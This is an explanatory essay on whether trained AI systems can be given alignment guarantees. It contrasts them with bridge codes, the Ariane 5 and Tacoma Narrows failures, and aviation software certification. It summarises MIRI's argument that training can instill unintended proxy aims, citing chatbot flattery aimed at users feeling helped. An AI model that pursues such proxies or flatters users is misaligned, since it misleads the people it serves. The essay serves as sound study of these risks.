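# Whether alignment guarantees are possible for trained rather than designed AI systems

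## How a trained system differs from a designed one, and what a guarantee would mean

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what its makers intend, including in situations they never tested. Most AI systems now in wide use, including chatbots, are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. An automatic process called training adjusts the numbers inside a network until its outputs score well on many examples, and nobody writes down the rules the network follows. By contrast, people specify the structure of a bridge or a cipher and can usually explain what each part does.

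Researchers disagree about whether anyone can guarantee the behaviour of a trained system. Part of the disagreement is factual, about how much people can learn from the inside of a network. Part of it arises because people use "guarantee" to mean a mathematical proof, a statistical estimate or an engineer's well-founded confidence.

### One weight, two updates

Training adjusts the numbers in a network, called its weights, usually by gradient descent. A model with a single weight can show how this works. Suppose a courier firm wants to predict the cost of a delivery from its distance. The model multiplies the distance in kilometres by its weight, *w*. The firm has one past delivery to learn from, which covered 2 kilometres and cost 6 euros. The firm measures the model's error as the square of the difference between the predicted and actual cost.

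*w* starts at 1, so the model predicts 2 euros. This is 4 euros too low, which gives an error of 4² = 16. Gradient descent then computes the slope of the error, which is how fast the error changes as *w* increases. The slope is 2 × distance × (predicted cost − actual cost), here 2 × 2 × (2 − 6) = −16. Because the slope is negative, increasing *w* slightly reduces the error, so the procedure raises *w* by a small fraction of the slope's size. With a fraction of 0.05, *w* goes from 1 to 1.8. The next update repeats the calculation from 1.8.

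| | Weight *w* | Predicted cost of 2 km | Error | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 16 | −16 |
| After one update | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.76 | −9.6 |
| After two updates | 2.28 | 4.56 | 2.07 | −5.76 |

Each further update closes two-fifths of the remaining distance to *w* = 3, where the model fits the delivery exactly.

People chose the form of the model, the data, the error measure, the starting value and the step size here, but nobody chose the value 2.28. The same is true of large networks. Their makers choose an architecture (which operations the network performs and how its parts connect), the training data and an objective, and the updates then set the values of billions of weights. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) states, "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge." Makers can still push the result towards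 a readable form, as OpenAI did in that work by forcing most of the weights to zero in small language models called weight-sparse transformers.

This is why two people can disagree about whether experts understand AI and both be partly right. *Why does gradient descent matter?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, points out that AI researchers do write ordinary, intelligible code, but that this code is the machinery for adjusting the numbers. The AI is the numbers. (The site accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, MIRI, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI.)

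With one weight the distinction hardly matters, since anyone can recognise a value near 3 as a price per kilometre. In an ordinary large network, each neuron, a small unit that combines incoming numbers into one outgoing number, connects to thousands of others, and most neurons seem to serve several functions at once. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, also on the If Anyone Builds It site, contrasts this with IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov and whose engineers could have explained what every number in it meant. In *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) compares how long it would take to explain a behaviour in each kind of system. If an aircraft tends to pitch left in unusually low air pressure, its designers can probably work out why fairly soon. If a language model reliably answers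 "apple" to some prompt, it might take decades to explain satisfactorily why it didn't answer "banana". Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, has advanced since then, but researchers still cannot explain most of what a large model does.

### The argument that AI is "grown, not crafted"

People who build these systems often compare their work to gardening. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, credits his co-founder Chris Olah with the remark that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg of Harvard compares a language model to a tomato plant, which a gardener can water and weed without knowing how it works.

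In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, Soares and Yudkowsky use the comparison to argue against trusting trained systems. Gradient descent strengthens whatever improves the score, which may not be what the programmer intended, and it tends to pick up the mechanisms that are easiest to reach. Their example is the squirrel, which hoards nuts by instinct rather than planning for winter, because evolution could produce the instinct long before squirrels had brains able to plan. Most important for guarantees, they argue that different internal mechanisms can produce the same outputs on all the training data but different outputs elsewhere.

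Adding a second weight to the courier's model shows this. The model now takes distance and driving time as inputs and computes the cost as *a* × kilometres + *b* × minutes. The firm intends to charge by distance alone, at 3 euros per kilometre. In every past delivery, though, the van covered one kilometre a minute, so the two inputs were always equal, and any pair of weights that adds up to 3 fits the records perfectly. Gradient descent starting from *a* = 0 and *b* = 0 raises both weights equally and ends at 1.5 and 1.5. Starting from 1 and 0, it ends at 2 and 1. For a 2-kilometre trip that takes 10 minutes in traffic, the first model predicts 18 euros and the second predicts 14, while the firm's intended rule gives 6. No test on the old records could have distinguished the two models from each other or from the intended rule.

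A chatbot could likewise aim to help users or to get users to say they were helped. Soares and Yudkowsky argue that the training data fit both aims equally well, and they see the flattery of recent chatbots as a sign that training has produced something closer to the second. Their reading is plausible, but the flattery alone doesn't establish what the network computes, since a mixture of mechanisms could also produce it.

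Nobody seriously contests the ambiguity, which is a matter of arithmetic, but how often it does harm, and how badly, is far less certain. In the courier's case, one delivery through traffic would have separated the candidate rules, and large training sets contain many examples that separate rules in this way. It is hard, though, to know which example is missing. Soares and Yudkowsky use evolution to support their expectation that powerful AI will end up with alien aims. Humans evolved a taste for sugar because sweetness once went with nutrition, and then invented junk food. Critics answer that natural selection and gradient descent work by different mechanisms, so an outcome of one is weak evidence about the other.

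MIRI's *The Problem* argues that developers can train and test for observable behaviour but have no method for putting a particular inner property into a system or verifying that it is there. MIRI also expects that it is possible in principle to build AI without these defects, so its argument is about present methods and does not claim that guarantees are impossible.

### Two replies

Soares (2023) had earlier argued in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* that AI used to be a science, in which people tried to build a theory of cognition, but had become the construction of enormous networks with little interest in understanding them. Commenters on the post thought this was backwards. They argued that researchers finally have working machine intelligence to study, and that deep learning is a young science that gathers its facts by building things. One cited the Wright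 brothers, who found that much of the accepted theory of flight was wrong, measured wings themselves, and learned to steer while making better gliders.

*Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn* extends the hope to future systems, proposing that general principles about how networks learn would carry over to them even where particular techniques for controlling today's systems fail. This assumes that such principles exist and that future systems will still be neural networks. A fair test of progress, from Soares's post, is whether researchers can write by hand small programs that do what only trained systems could do before, or can predict a network's odd failures before anyone observes them. He also warns that a well-tested theory can fail under new conditions, which matters for any guarantee based on one. Newtonian mechanics passed a vast number of tests but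 fails near the speed of light, and an AI powerful enough to be dangerous would operate in conditions that no laboratory had reproduced.

The other reply is that a network is in one respect far more open than a brain. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, introduced a "white box argument" for optimism in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), and she and Quintin Pope developed it in the essay that Byrnes answers. Black-box access means seeing only a system's inputs and outputs, while white-box access also includes reading its weights and its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes. Parents and teachers have only black-box access to a child, so they must rely on rewards, punishments and example. A developer can read every weight of a network and calculate how to adjust each one slightly to bring the output closer to the desired one.

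Byrnes grants all of that, and notes that nobody could do the same even to a mouse. He also thinks the labels have caused more arguments than they are worth, because different fields use "white box" differently. For example, gradient descent needs white-box access, since it uses the slope of the loss for every weight, but it doesn't require any understanding of what the weights do.

Access does sometimes lead to understanding. The site's page on expert knowledge describes a demonstration by Transluce, an independent research lab, on a small language model that kept answering that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. The researchers looked up which activations were strongest at the word "bigger" and found several associated with dates, Bible verses and the attacks of September 11. When they suppressed those activations, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded the work, and remarked that the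 same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program. The researchers had diagnosed one error in one small model, which is far too little to support a claim about every question a user might ask.

### What would count as a guarantee

After its two updates, the courier's one-weight model predicts a cost between 0 and 114 euros for any distance from 0 to 50 kilometres, because 2.28 × 50 = 114. This is a proof about a trained system, and it holds even though nobody designed the number 2.28. So training does not by itself rule out proofs. But the proof does not show whether the predictions are right. For 50 kilometres, the model predicts 114 euros, while the true cost is 150.

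A proof of this kind always holds relative to a model of the world, which here is a range of distances and the assumption that the computer multiplies correctly. The proof also needs a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. "Between 0 and 114 euros" is much easier to state precisely than "helpful". Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification for every input the proof covers.

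A statistical bound requires only black-box access, and the method works for a network of any size. Suppose the firm checks 3,000 randomly chosen deliveries and finds no bad predictions. If the true failure rate were above one in a thousand, the chance of this result would be less than 5 per cent, so the firm can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand. The claim is no longer supported when conditions change, such as when the firm expands into a city with traffic jams. Even a rate of one in a thousand could mean a thousand bad predictions in a million deliveries, and for some uses of AI even one would be unacceptable.

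When engineers judge a bridge safe, they often rely on its spare strength and the record of similar bridges as well as on calculations. Their confidence rests on assurance, the whole body of grounds for trusting a system, which includes proofs, tests, safety margins, operating history and review. A guarantee in the strict sense follows from stated assumptions, by proof or by a statistical bound. Much of what the public takes for guarantees in engineering is assurance rather than a guarantee in this sense.

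The subject of the claim matters just as much. A proof may cover one component, such as a network that advises a pilot to turn, without showing that the sensors feeding it work. A checker may confirm a single output, as when someone verifies that 7 × 13 = 91 without knowing how the factors were found. A theorem may show that a training procedure will very probably yield a good model if it gets enough data of the right sort. The public cares about the whole system in use, including its users, its other software and people who try to misuse it. Extending a claim about one part to the whole system requires further argument.

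A checker is sound if it never passes a bad system, and complete if it never rejects a good one. Suppose no delivery of up to 50 kilometres may cost more than 200 euros. A checker that tries only whole numbers of kilometres is unsound, because it could pass a model that breaks the rule at 7.5. Now suppose a model computes the cost as 5 times the distance minus 2 times the distance. Its true maximum is 150 euros, so it obeys the rule. A checker that bounds each term separately would combine the highest value of the first with the lowest value of the second, get 250 − 0 = 250 euros, and reject the model. That checker is sound but incomplete. In safety work, rejecting a good system is generally preferred to passing a bad one, though a checker that rejects nearly everything is of little use. For programs in general, no checker can be sound, complete and certain to finish, a limit called undecidability.

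Safety claims about bridges, ciphers and neural networks are easier to compare if we ask what exactly each one guarantees, what the guarantee depends on, and where it stops applying. The courier's small proof guarantees a cost between 0 and 114 euros for distances up to 50 kilometres, and it depends on a fixed weight and correct multiplication.

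## Bridges and rockets: safety margins, known loads and failures outside them

Assurance that a bridge will stand begins with laboratory tests of how strong steel and concrete are and how much samples vary. Engineers model the loads, including the bridge's own weight, traffic, wind and earthquakes. A design code sets safety factors that keep the calculated strength well above the calculated load. Once the bridge is open, inspectors look for rust and cracks. When a bridge collapses, the committees that write the codes may revise them.

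### How a design code separates strength from load

For each part of a bridge, designers compare the load effect, such as the force bending a girder, with the resistance, the force the girder can bear. Until about 1970, American designers used a single safety factor to keep the load effect below the resistance. For steel in tension the factor was about 1.8, so the stress had to stay below the steel's nominal limit divided by 1.8. According to Caltrans' *Bridge Design Specifications* (2024), a chapter of the California transport department's bridge design manual, code-writers chose such factors mainly from experience and judgement. A single factor also applies the same margin to the weight of a concrete deck, which engineers know closely, and to traffic, which varies far more.

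The American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO), which publishes the national bridge code, adopted load and resistance factor design in 1994. This method gives each kind of load its own factor. Designers multiply the weight of the structure by 1.25, the weight of asphalt and utilities by 1.5, and the traffic load by 1.75. They multiply the calculated strength by a resistance factor, usually below 1, to allow for weak material, undersized parts and inaccurate formulas. A part passes if its reduced strength is at least as large as the sum of the increased loads. Suppose the structure puts 100 units of load on a girder, the asphalt 10 and the traffic 80. The increased loads add up to 125 + 15 + 140 = 280. With a resistance factor of 0.9, the girder needs a calculated strength of about 311 units to carry an actual load of 190.

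Code-writers choose the factors to reach a target value of the reliability index. This is the gap between mean strength and mean load, divided by their combined spread:

reliability index = (mean strength − mean load) / √(σ²<sub>strength</sub> + σ²<sub>load</sub>)

Here σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how far values typically lie from the mean. If a girder has a mean strength of 200 and a mean load of 100, each with a standard deviation of 20, the combined spread is √(400 + 400), or about 28.3, and the index is 100/28.3, or about 3.5. If strength and load vary independently and both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the chance that the load exceeds the strength is about 2 in 10,000.

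| | Mean strength | Mean load | Standard deviation of each | Reliability index | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original girder | 200 | 100 | 20 | 3.5 | 2 in 10,000 |
| Heavier load | 200 | 150 | 20 | 1.8 | 4 in 100 |
| Same means, wider spread | 200 | 100 | 30 | 2.4 | 9 in 1,000 |

If the mean load rises by half, to 150, the girder becomes nearly 200 times as likely to fail, although its mean strength is still a third higher than the mean load. The girder is also much less safe than calculated if the engineer gets the means right but underestimates the spread.

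The factors let a designer reach the target without doing any statistics. Code-writers picked load factors that put the enlarged load two standard deviations above the mean, according to *Revised load and resistance factors for the AASHTO LRFD Bridge Design Specifications*. For the original girder, a load factor of 1.4 raises the mean load from 100 to 140, and a resistance factor of 0.7 reduces the strength from 200 to 140, so the girder just passes. With a mean load of 150, the enlarged load is 210 and the girder fails, so the designer makes it stronger. The check covers only loads that somebody has entered.

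### Where the target comes from

AASHTO (2010) gives the target for strength as a reliability index of 3.5, which corresponds to a 2 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the limit over a design life of 75 years. Caltrans still gave 3.5 as the basis of the national code in its 2024 manual. The code's tenth edition has an extensively revised chapter on loads, according to AASHTO Journal's *AASHTO Issues 10th LRFD Bridge Design Spec Edition*. Burrows (2026), in *Approval of the Use of Structural Design Standards*, approved that edition for the Federal Highway Administration but did not make it compulsory.

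To set the target index of 3.5, the code-writers selected about 200 representative bridges, simulated 175 more from them, and calculated the index that the older rules had produced in each. The results varied widely, but 3.5 was typical. The code-writers therefore based the target on a level of safety that engineers already found satisfactory, not on a theory of acceptable risk. Caltrans treats the index mainly as a way to compare groups of bridges.

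The failure chance attached to it is much less certain. To confirm 2 in 10,000 by observation alone, with the 95 per cent confidence of the courier example, engineers would have to watch about 15,000 girders for 75 years each and see no failures. The number comes from the model instead, and part of the model had little evidence behind it. Andrzej Nowak, who documented the original calibration, and Karina Popok write in ASPIRE (2026), a concrete-bridge magazine, that the calibration's statistics relied on a very limited truck survey from Ontario in the 1970s and, to a large extent, on expert judgement. However, the figure describes one member, not a whole bridge. An earlier article in ASPIRE (2008) explains that when one girder softens, the deck can pass its load to the neighbouring girders, which gives the bridge a reserve that the calculation leaves out.

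European codes aim for a reliability index of 3.8 over 50 years. Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023), in *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, calculated the index that designs following the rules would achieve. Countries can choose among three versions of the main design equation, and the average index was between about 3.5 and 3.7, depending on the version. Under the version with the highest average, individual cases ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, which taken literally means from about 8 failures in 1,000 to 3 in a million. The researchers warn that the absolute values depend on their assumptions, and add that nobody has reported higher failure rates as a result of these rules. The good record of ordinary bridges is at least as strong a reason for confidence as the calculated probabilities.

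### Tacoma Narrows, 1940

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed on 7 November 1940, a few months after it opened, in a wind of about 42 miles per hour. The federal government appointed three engineers to investigate. Their report, *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff, 1941), concluded that the bridge could safely resist all the static, or steady, forces that designers usually considered, including wind. The bridge failed under dynamic forces, which change as the structure moves, and the report noted that the usual stiffness criteria did not necessarily apply to these.

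The bridge was unusually flexible because its roadway was only 1/72 as wide as the main span was long, and the solid girders that stiffened it were only 8 feet deep. STRUCTURE's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940*, which reprints the investigators' conclusions, reports that on the last morning the deck first rose and fell 38 times a minute. Then a clamp slipped on the north cable, and the deck began to twist, tilting 45 degrees one way and then the other. The twisting changed how air flowed around the deck, and the air pushed in time with the twisting and strengthened it, which engineers call torsional flutter. About an hour later, most of the main span fell into Puget Sound.

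Wind had wrecked suspension bridges before the Tacoma Narrows collapse, including those at Wheeling, Lewiston-Queenston and Niagara-Clifton, and the engineering literature had documented these failures well (Griggs 2022). According to the Washington State Department of Transportation's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*, the leading designers of the 1930s blamed the early failures on heavy traffic and poor workmanship, and thought of a bridge's stiffness mainly as protection against traffic. Four months after the collapse, J. K. Finch of Columbia University reviewed a century of such failures and concluded that the difficulties were not new but "had simply been forgotten".

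 A design code or a body of practice protects against past failures only if engineers write the right lesson into it.

The bridge's motion was also a warning. The deck had moved visibly up and down since construction, and the owners were trying out ways to damp it, but nobody believed the bridge was unsafe. Without an adequate theory, they could not tell from observation which movements were dangerous.

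Engineers still disagree about the exact mechanism of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse, but they agree that the long, shallow, narrow and light span contributed to it. This understanding was enough to build a better bridge, which opened in 1950 and still carries traffic. It has open trusses 33 feet deep and gratings in the deck that let wind through. The United States government now requires wind-tunnel tests of a model for every bridge it helps pay for.

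### Ariane 5 flight 501, 1996

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a European rocket, veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, Lübeck and colleagues, 1996), traced the loss to a few lines of reused software.

The rocket measured its movement with an inertial reference system, a unit with gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer. The unit's software came almost unchanged from the earlier Ariane 4. One part of the program aligned the unit before launch and had no purpose after lift-off. But it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, because on Ariane 4 this had allowed a quick restart after a late hold in the countdown.

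During those seconds the program converted a value related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit number into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. The value could not get that high on Ariane 4's path, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the value went over the limit. The computer running the program detected the error and shut down, as its specification required. A back-up unit running identical software had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated it as flight data. The main computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket broke up.

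The engineers had considered this type of error. They identified seven variables that could cause it and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload and partly because they reasoned that these values either had physical limits or had a large margin of safety. This was true of horizontal velocity on Ariane 4, but nobody checked it again for Ariane 5. The assumption played the same role as the limit of 50 kilometres in the courier's proof. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the unit's tests did not include it. In simulations of the whole flight, engineers replaced the real units with software models. The board found that a ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the fault.

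Redundancy did not help either, because a second unit protects against a random breakdown in the first but not against a design error in software they share. The board objected to the project's habit of considering software correct until someone showed a fault in it, and recommended assuming software is faulty until it is shown to be correct.

### How often new rockets fail

Ariane 501 was not unusual as a first flight, although its cause was peculiar. According to Slingshot's *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure*, based on the space company's launch database, new rockets introduced since 2010 had the following record by early 2025:

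| Flight | Failures | Rockets that had flown it | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | 40 | 45% |
| Second | 7 | 26 | 27% |
| Third | 1 | 18 | 6% |
| Fourth | 2 | 13 | 15% |
| Fifth | 0 | 12 | 0% |

By comparison, Slingshot's *2024 launch failure rate improves despite late losses* lists eight failures among all 259 orbital launch attempts of 2024, about 3 per cent. The high failure rate for first flights extends beyond recent start-ups. Seradata's *Analysis and Data* gives losses of about 50 per cent on first flights and 30 per cent on second flights for brand-new rockets since 1990.

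Much of the improvement probably comes from engineers finding and repairing faults between flights. Some of it may be a selection effect, since only 12 of the 40 rockets had flown five times, and a company whose rocket keeps failing may run out of money before its fifth flight. The later rows contain so few flights that one more failure would change them noticeably.

Before launch, engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how likely each known fault is and combine the estimates into a chance of failure for the whole rocket. New launch vehicles have failed on early flights significantly more often than these assessments predicted, according to *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, which draws on launches from 1980 to 2017. Optimistic estimates for known faults could account for some of the difference. Another likely reason is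 that an assessment cannot include a fault nobody has thought of, such as the one in Ariane 5's alignment program. American range safety agencies came to regard the record of earlier rockets as the best predictor for a new one.

### What a specified structure buys

Because engineers know what each part of a bridge does, they can calculate how the bridge would behave in conditions it has never experienced. Clark Eldridge, a Washington State engineer, drew up an earlier design for Tacoma Narrows with a stiffening truss 25 feet deep. Nobody built it, but engineers who have studied the drawings are confident it would have survived the wind that destroyed the bridge built instead. After the Ariane failure, investigators ran the inertial reference unit's software with the real trajectory and reproduced the whole chain of events. Engineers could have run the same simulation before the launch.

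A known structure also makes it easier to repair the cause of a failure instead of hiding the symptom. The board's first recommendation was to switch off the alignment function at lift-off, because it could see what the function did and that the flight didn't need it. People who describe neural networks as "grown, not crafted" have a strong point here, since engineers can rarely remove one mechanism from a large network and be sure what else will change.

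But Moisseiff's bridge and the Ariane software were carefully designed and still failed. Their designers could have analysed the twisting deck or the oversized number if they had thought to, though the bridge's designers would also have needed enough aerodynamic theory. A specified structure lets people answer such questions, but they still have to think to ask them. The reliability index has the same limit, since a girder can score 3.5 against every load in the code and still be destroyed by a load outside it.

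Othmar Ammann, one of the three Tacoma investigators, thought that this problem would recur whenever engineers built something on a new scale, where "neither theory nor practical experience furnish an adequate guide". He believed that they must then rely on judgement and accept that progress will involve some failures. At Tacoma, the three people on the bridge crawled to safety, and engineers could study the wreck before they built the next bridge. Learning from failures also works for rockets that fly without a crew. It would be a poor way to establish the safety of an AI system if people could not recover from its first serious failure, which is the case that most concerns MIRI.

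## Aircraft software: what certification rests on, and how it treats trained components

A regulator must certify an airliner's design before the aircraft can carry passengers. For failures that would destroy the aircraft, regulators set the allowed probability so low that no manufacturer could show by testing that its software meets the limit. They instead approve the software mainly on evidence of how people wrote and checked it. Part of that evidence links each piece of the program to something its makers intended, which nobody can yet do for the weights of a neural network.

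### Where one in a billion comes from

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires catastrophic failures, which would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, to be "extremely improbable". Its guidance for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines this as a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour.

The figure goes back to the British regulator's work on Concorde in the 1960s. Officials estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. They therefore set a limit of one in ten million flight hours for all such failures combined. Adding up every hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the limit, one in a billion. The FAA has kept the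 value because the safety of aircraft in service has been acceptable, much as bridge engineers based their target on existing bridges they considered acceptable.

The FAA's rules require more than a low calculated probability of failure. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely it is, and a calculated probability of one in a billion doesn't count if experience shows that the failure happens.

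### Why testing cannot show it

If software fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for *t* hours without failing is e^(−λt), which falls to 5 per cent when λt is about 3. So after *t* hours with no failures, engineers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 3/*t*. (The courier firm used the same rule when it checked 3,000 deliveries.) To show that the rate is below one failure in a billion hours, *t* must be 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years for one computer. A thousand computers running day and night would need 340 years, and any change to the program would mean starting the test again.

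Service experience can't close the gap either. If 5,000 aircraft of one type each fly 60,000 hours, they accumulate 300 million hours. Even with no failures in that time, the upper bound on the failure rate is one in 100 million per hour, ten times too high.

With hardware, engineers get around this by using redundant parts and multiplying their failure probabilities. They can test a pump that fails once in 100,000 hours, and if two such pumps fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This raises the question of whether the same method works for software.

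In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli argued that measuring how reliable such software is isn't feasible. They started from the fact that software does not wear out. A program is either correct or incorrect, and its failures look random only because its inputs arrive at random.

An aircraft might run three versions of a program, each written by a separate team, and act on the majority vote. If each version fails on one run in a million and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail on the same run is about 3 in a trillion. At one run a second, the system would then fail in about 1 in 100 million one-hour flights. Without independence, the chance of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100.

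Separately written programs can share mistakes, as the identical Ariane units did. Programmers reason about the same problem and can go wrong in the same places, so their programs tend not to fail independently. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, John Knight and Nancy Leveson gave a million inputs to each of 27 separately written versions of a program. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

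Better programs might fail more independently, but nobody could confirm it. If two versions each failed once in 100,000 hours, independence would predict a joint failure once in 10 billion hours. Even if joint failures were a thousand times as frequent, a 100-year test would probably not show one.

Butler and Finelli also considered extrapolation, in which testers remove bugs one at a time and fit a curve to the falling failure rate. In one experiment a program's failure rate fell from 0.98 per input after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. On the fitted curve, a flight-control program would need 23 repairs to reach the required level, and finding the last of those bugs would take 340,000 years.

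Their argument has an exception. A system that receives one input a day would need only about 1.3 years of testing if testers can try each input in a tenth of a second. The exception does not cover flight controls, which process ten or more inputs a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly defends measuring software reliability as possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in all.

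Butler and Finelli argued that this left two options, weakening the reliability requirement or giving up on measuring whether software meets it. Regulators kept the requirement for the aircraft but gave up on measuring the reliability of its software.

### What regulators accept instead

Exhaustive testing can still be enough for a simple system. For complex systems, where nobody can list every state, the FAA accepts development assurance, a disciplined process for preventing and catching mistakes during development. The main standard for software is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. According to Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit*, compliance with the previous edition had been the primary route to approval for about two decades.

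The severity of the worst failure determines how strict the process must be.

| Worst effect of a failure | Permitted rate per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |
| Hazardous: a few people badly hurt or killed, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major: a significant loss of safety margin | 1 in 100,000 | C |
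| Minor: a slight loss of safety margin | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No effect on safety | No limit | E |

The standard sets 71 objectives, 43 of them concerning verification, according to Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools. Fewer apply at the lower levels. Under the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a manufacturer that chooses this route must satisfy every objective for its level and produce the evidence.

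Much of the work is tracing, in which engineers write down what the system must do, break that into detailed requirements, and link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. For many objectives at the higher levels, someone other than the author must check the work. The standard calls this independence, which is different from the statistical independence of failures.

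Suppose the software must sound a warning if the aircraft is below 500 feet and its landing gear is up. At Level A, tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Three tests are enough: low with the gear up (warning), high with the gear up (no warning), and low with the gear down (no warning). A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 tests, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

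Engineers then measure structural coverage, or how much of the code the tests have exercised. Code that no test reached may indicate a missing test, a missing requirement, or instructions that serve no purpose. If someone on the Ariane 5 project had traced the alignment program back to its reason for running in flight, they would have found that the reason applied only to Ariane 4.

All of this is evidence about a process, and a Level A program comes with no measured failure rate or probability of failure. In a set of slides, John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, paraphrases the attitude behind such standards as "Because we cannot demonstrate how well we've done, we'll show how hard we've tried". In *Scientific Certification*, he adds that there is little evidence about which practices work or whether doing more of them helps. The strongest reply to this criticism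 is the safety record of airliners, though it can't show which part of the process is responsible.

### The 737 MAX

The software that brought down two Boeing 737 MAX airliners met its requirements. Boeing added a function called MCAS because the MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up further when it was already high. If a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

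On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, the sensor in use gave a false high reading. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots tried to raise it, and MCAS pushed it down again. The crashes killed 346 people.

Boeing's hazard assessment had classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as major, because it assumed pilots would recognise and counter the problem within seconds. The rules allow a single fault to cause a major failure, so one sensor was acceptable. If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have excluded that design. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions without the other alarms that a false sensor reading sets off, all of which the real crews had to deal with at once.

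A 2020 law on aircraft certification included an instruction on documenting failure modes and pilots' response times, which the FAA's 2024 guidance carries out. If a manufacturer relies on the crew to contain a failure, the FAA now expects it to verify that pilots will notice the warning and have a reasonable chance of acting in time. The FAA still considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of crew error.

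Boeing could make a precise repair because engineers knew what MCAS did. The new version compares both sensors, activates once per event, and never moves the tail farther than pilots can counteract with the control column.

### What breaks when a component is trained

On an aircraft, a neural network runs as ordinary code that multiplies and adds. Engineers can trace, review and test that code under DO-178C, but the trained weights it uses are difficult to certify.

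If the courier firm's two-weight model had to meet the standard, a reviewer could not trace its weights to the requirements. In a hand-written program, the reviewer would find the number 3 and match it to the required 3 euros per kilometre, but neither trained pair of weights, 1.5 and 1.5 or 2 and 1, corresponds to anything the firm asked for. Structural coverage would not help either, because the program has no branches and a single delivery runs every line. Both models would pass with full coverage and still overcharge for a trip through traffic.

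When a manufacturer changes approved software, it must analyse which parts the change affects and verify those again. Retraining can alter every weight, so the whole trained component may need to be verified again.

Manufacturers want trained components mostly for tasks that nobody can specify in detail. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, gives the example of perception in poor visibility. A manufacturer can easily write "report a runway when one is in view", but nobody can break that down into requirements for individual pixels in fog. If someone could, the manufacturer would have much less need for training.

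### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes to shift scrutiny from the weights to the data and the training. It developed this approach, called learning assurance, in a joint study with the Swiss start-up Daedalean. Aviation Week covered the study in *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft*. Learning assurance consists of planned steps to establish, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the network will perform well enough on unseen inputs.

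For a network that spots runways, the developer would first define the operational design domain, the conditions in which the network may work, such as certain heights, kinds of weather, times of day and types of runway. The developer then writes requirements for the data, which must represent the whole domain and be labelled correctly. It documents how it trained the network and checks performance and stability on data set aside for this final test. Finally, it verifies that converting the network into code for the aircraft's computer has not changed the network's behaviour.

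The domain serves the same purpose as the 50-kilometre limit in the courier's proof, but it is harder to enforce. An aircraft can measure its height, but software may struggle to tell whether a camera image is similar enough to the training images.

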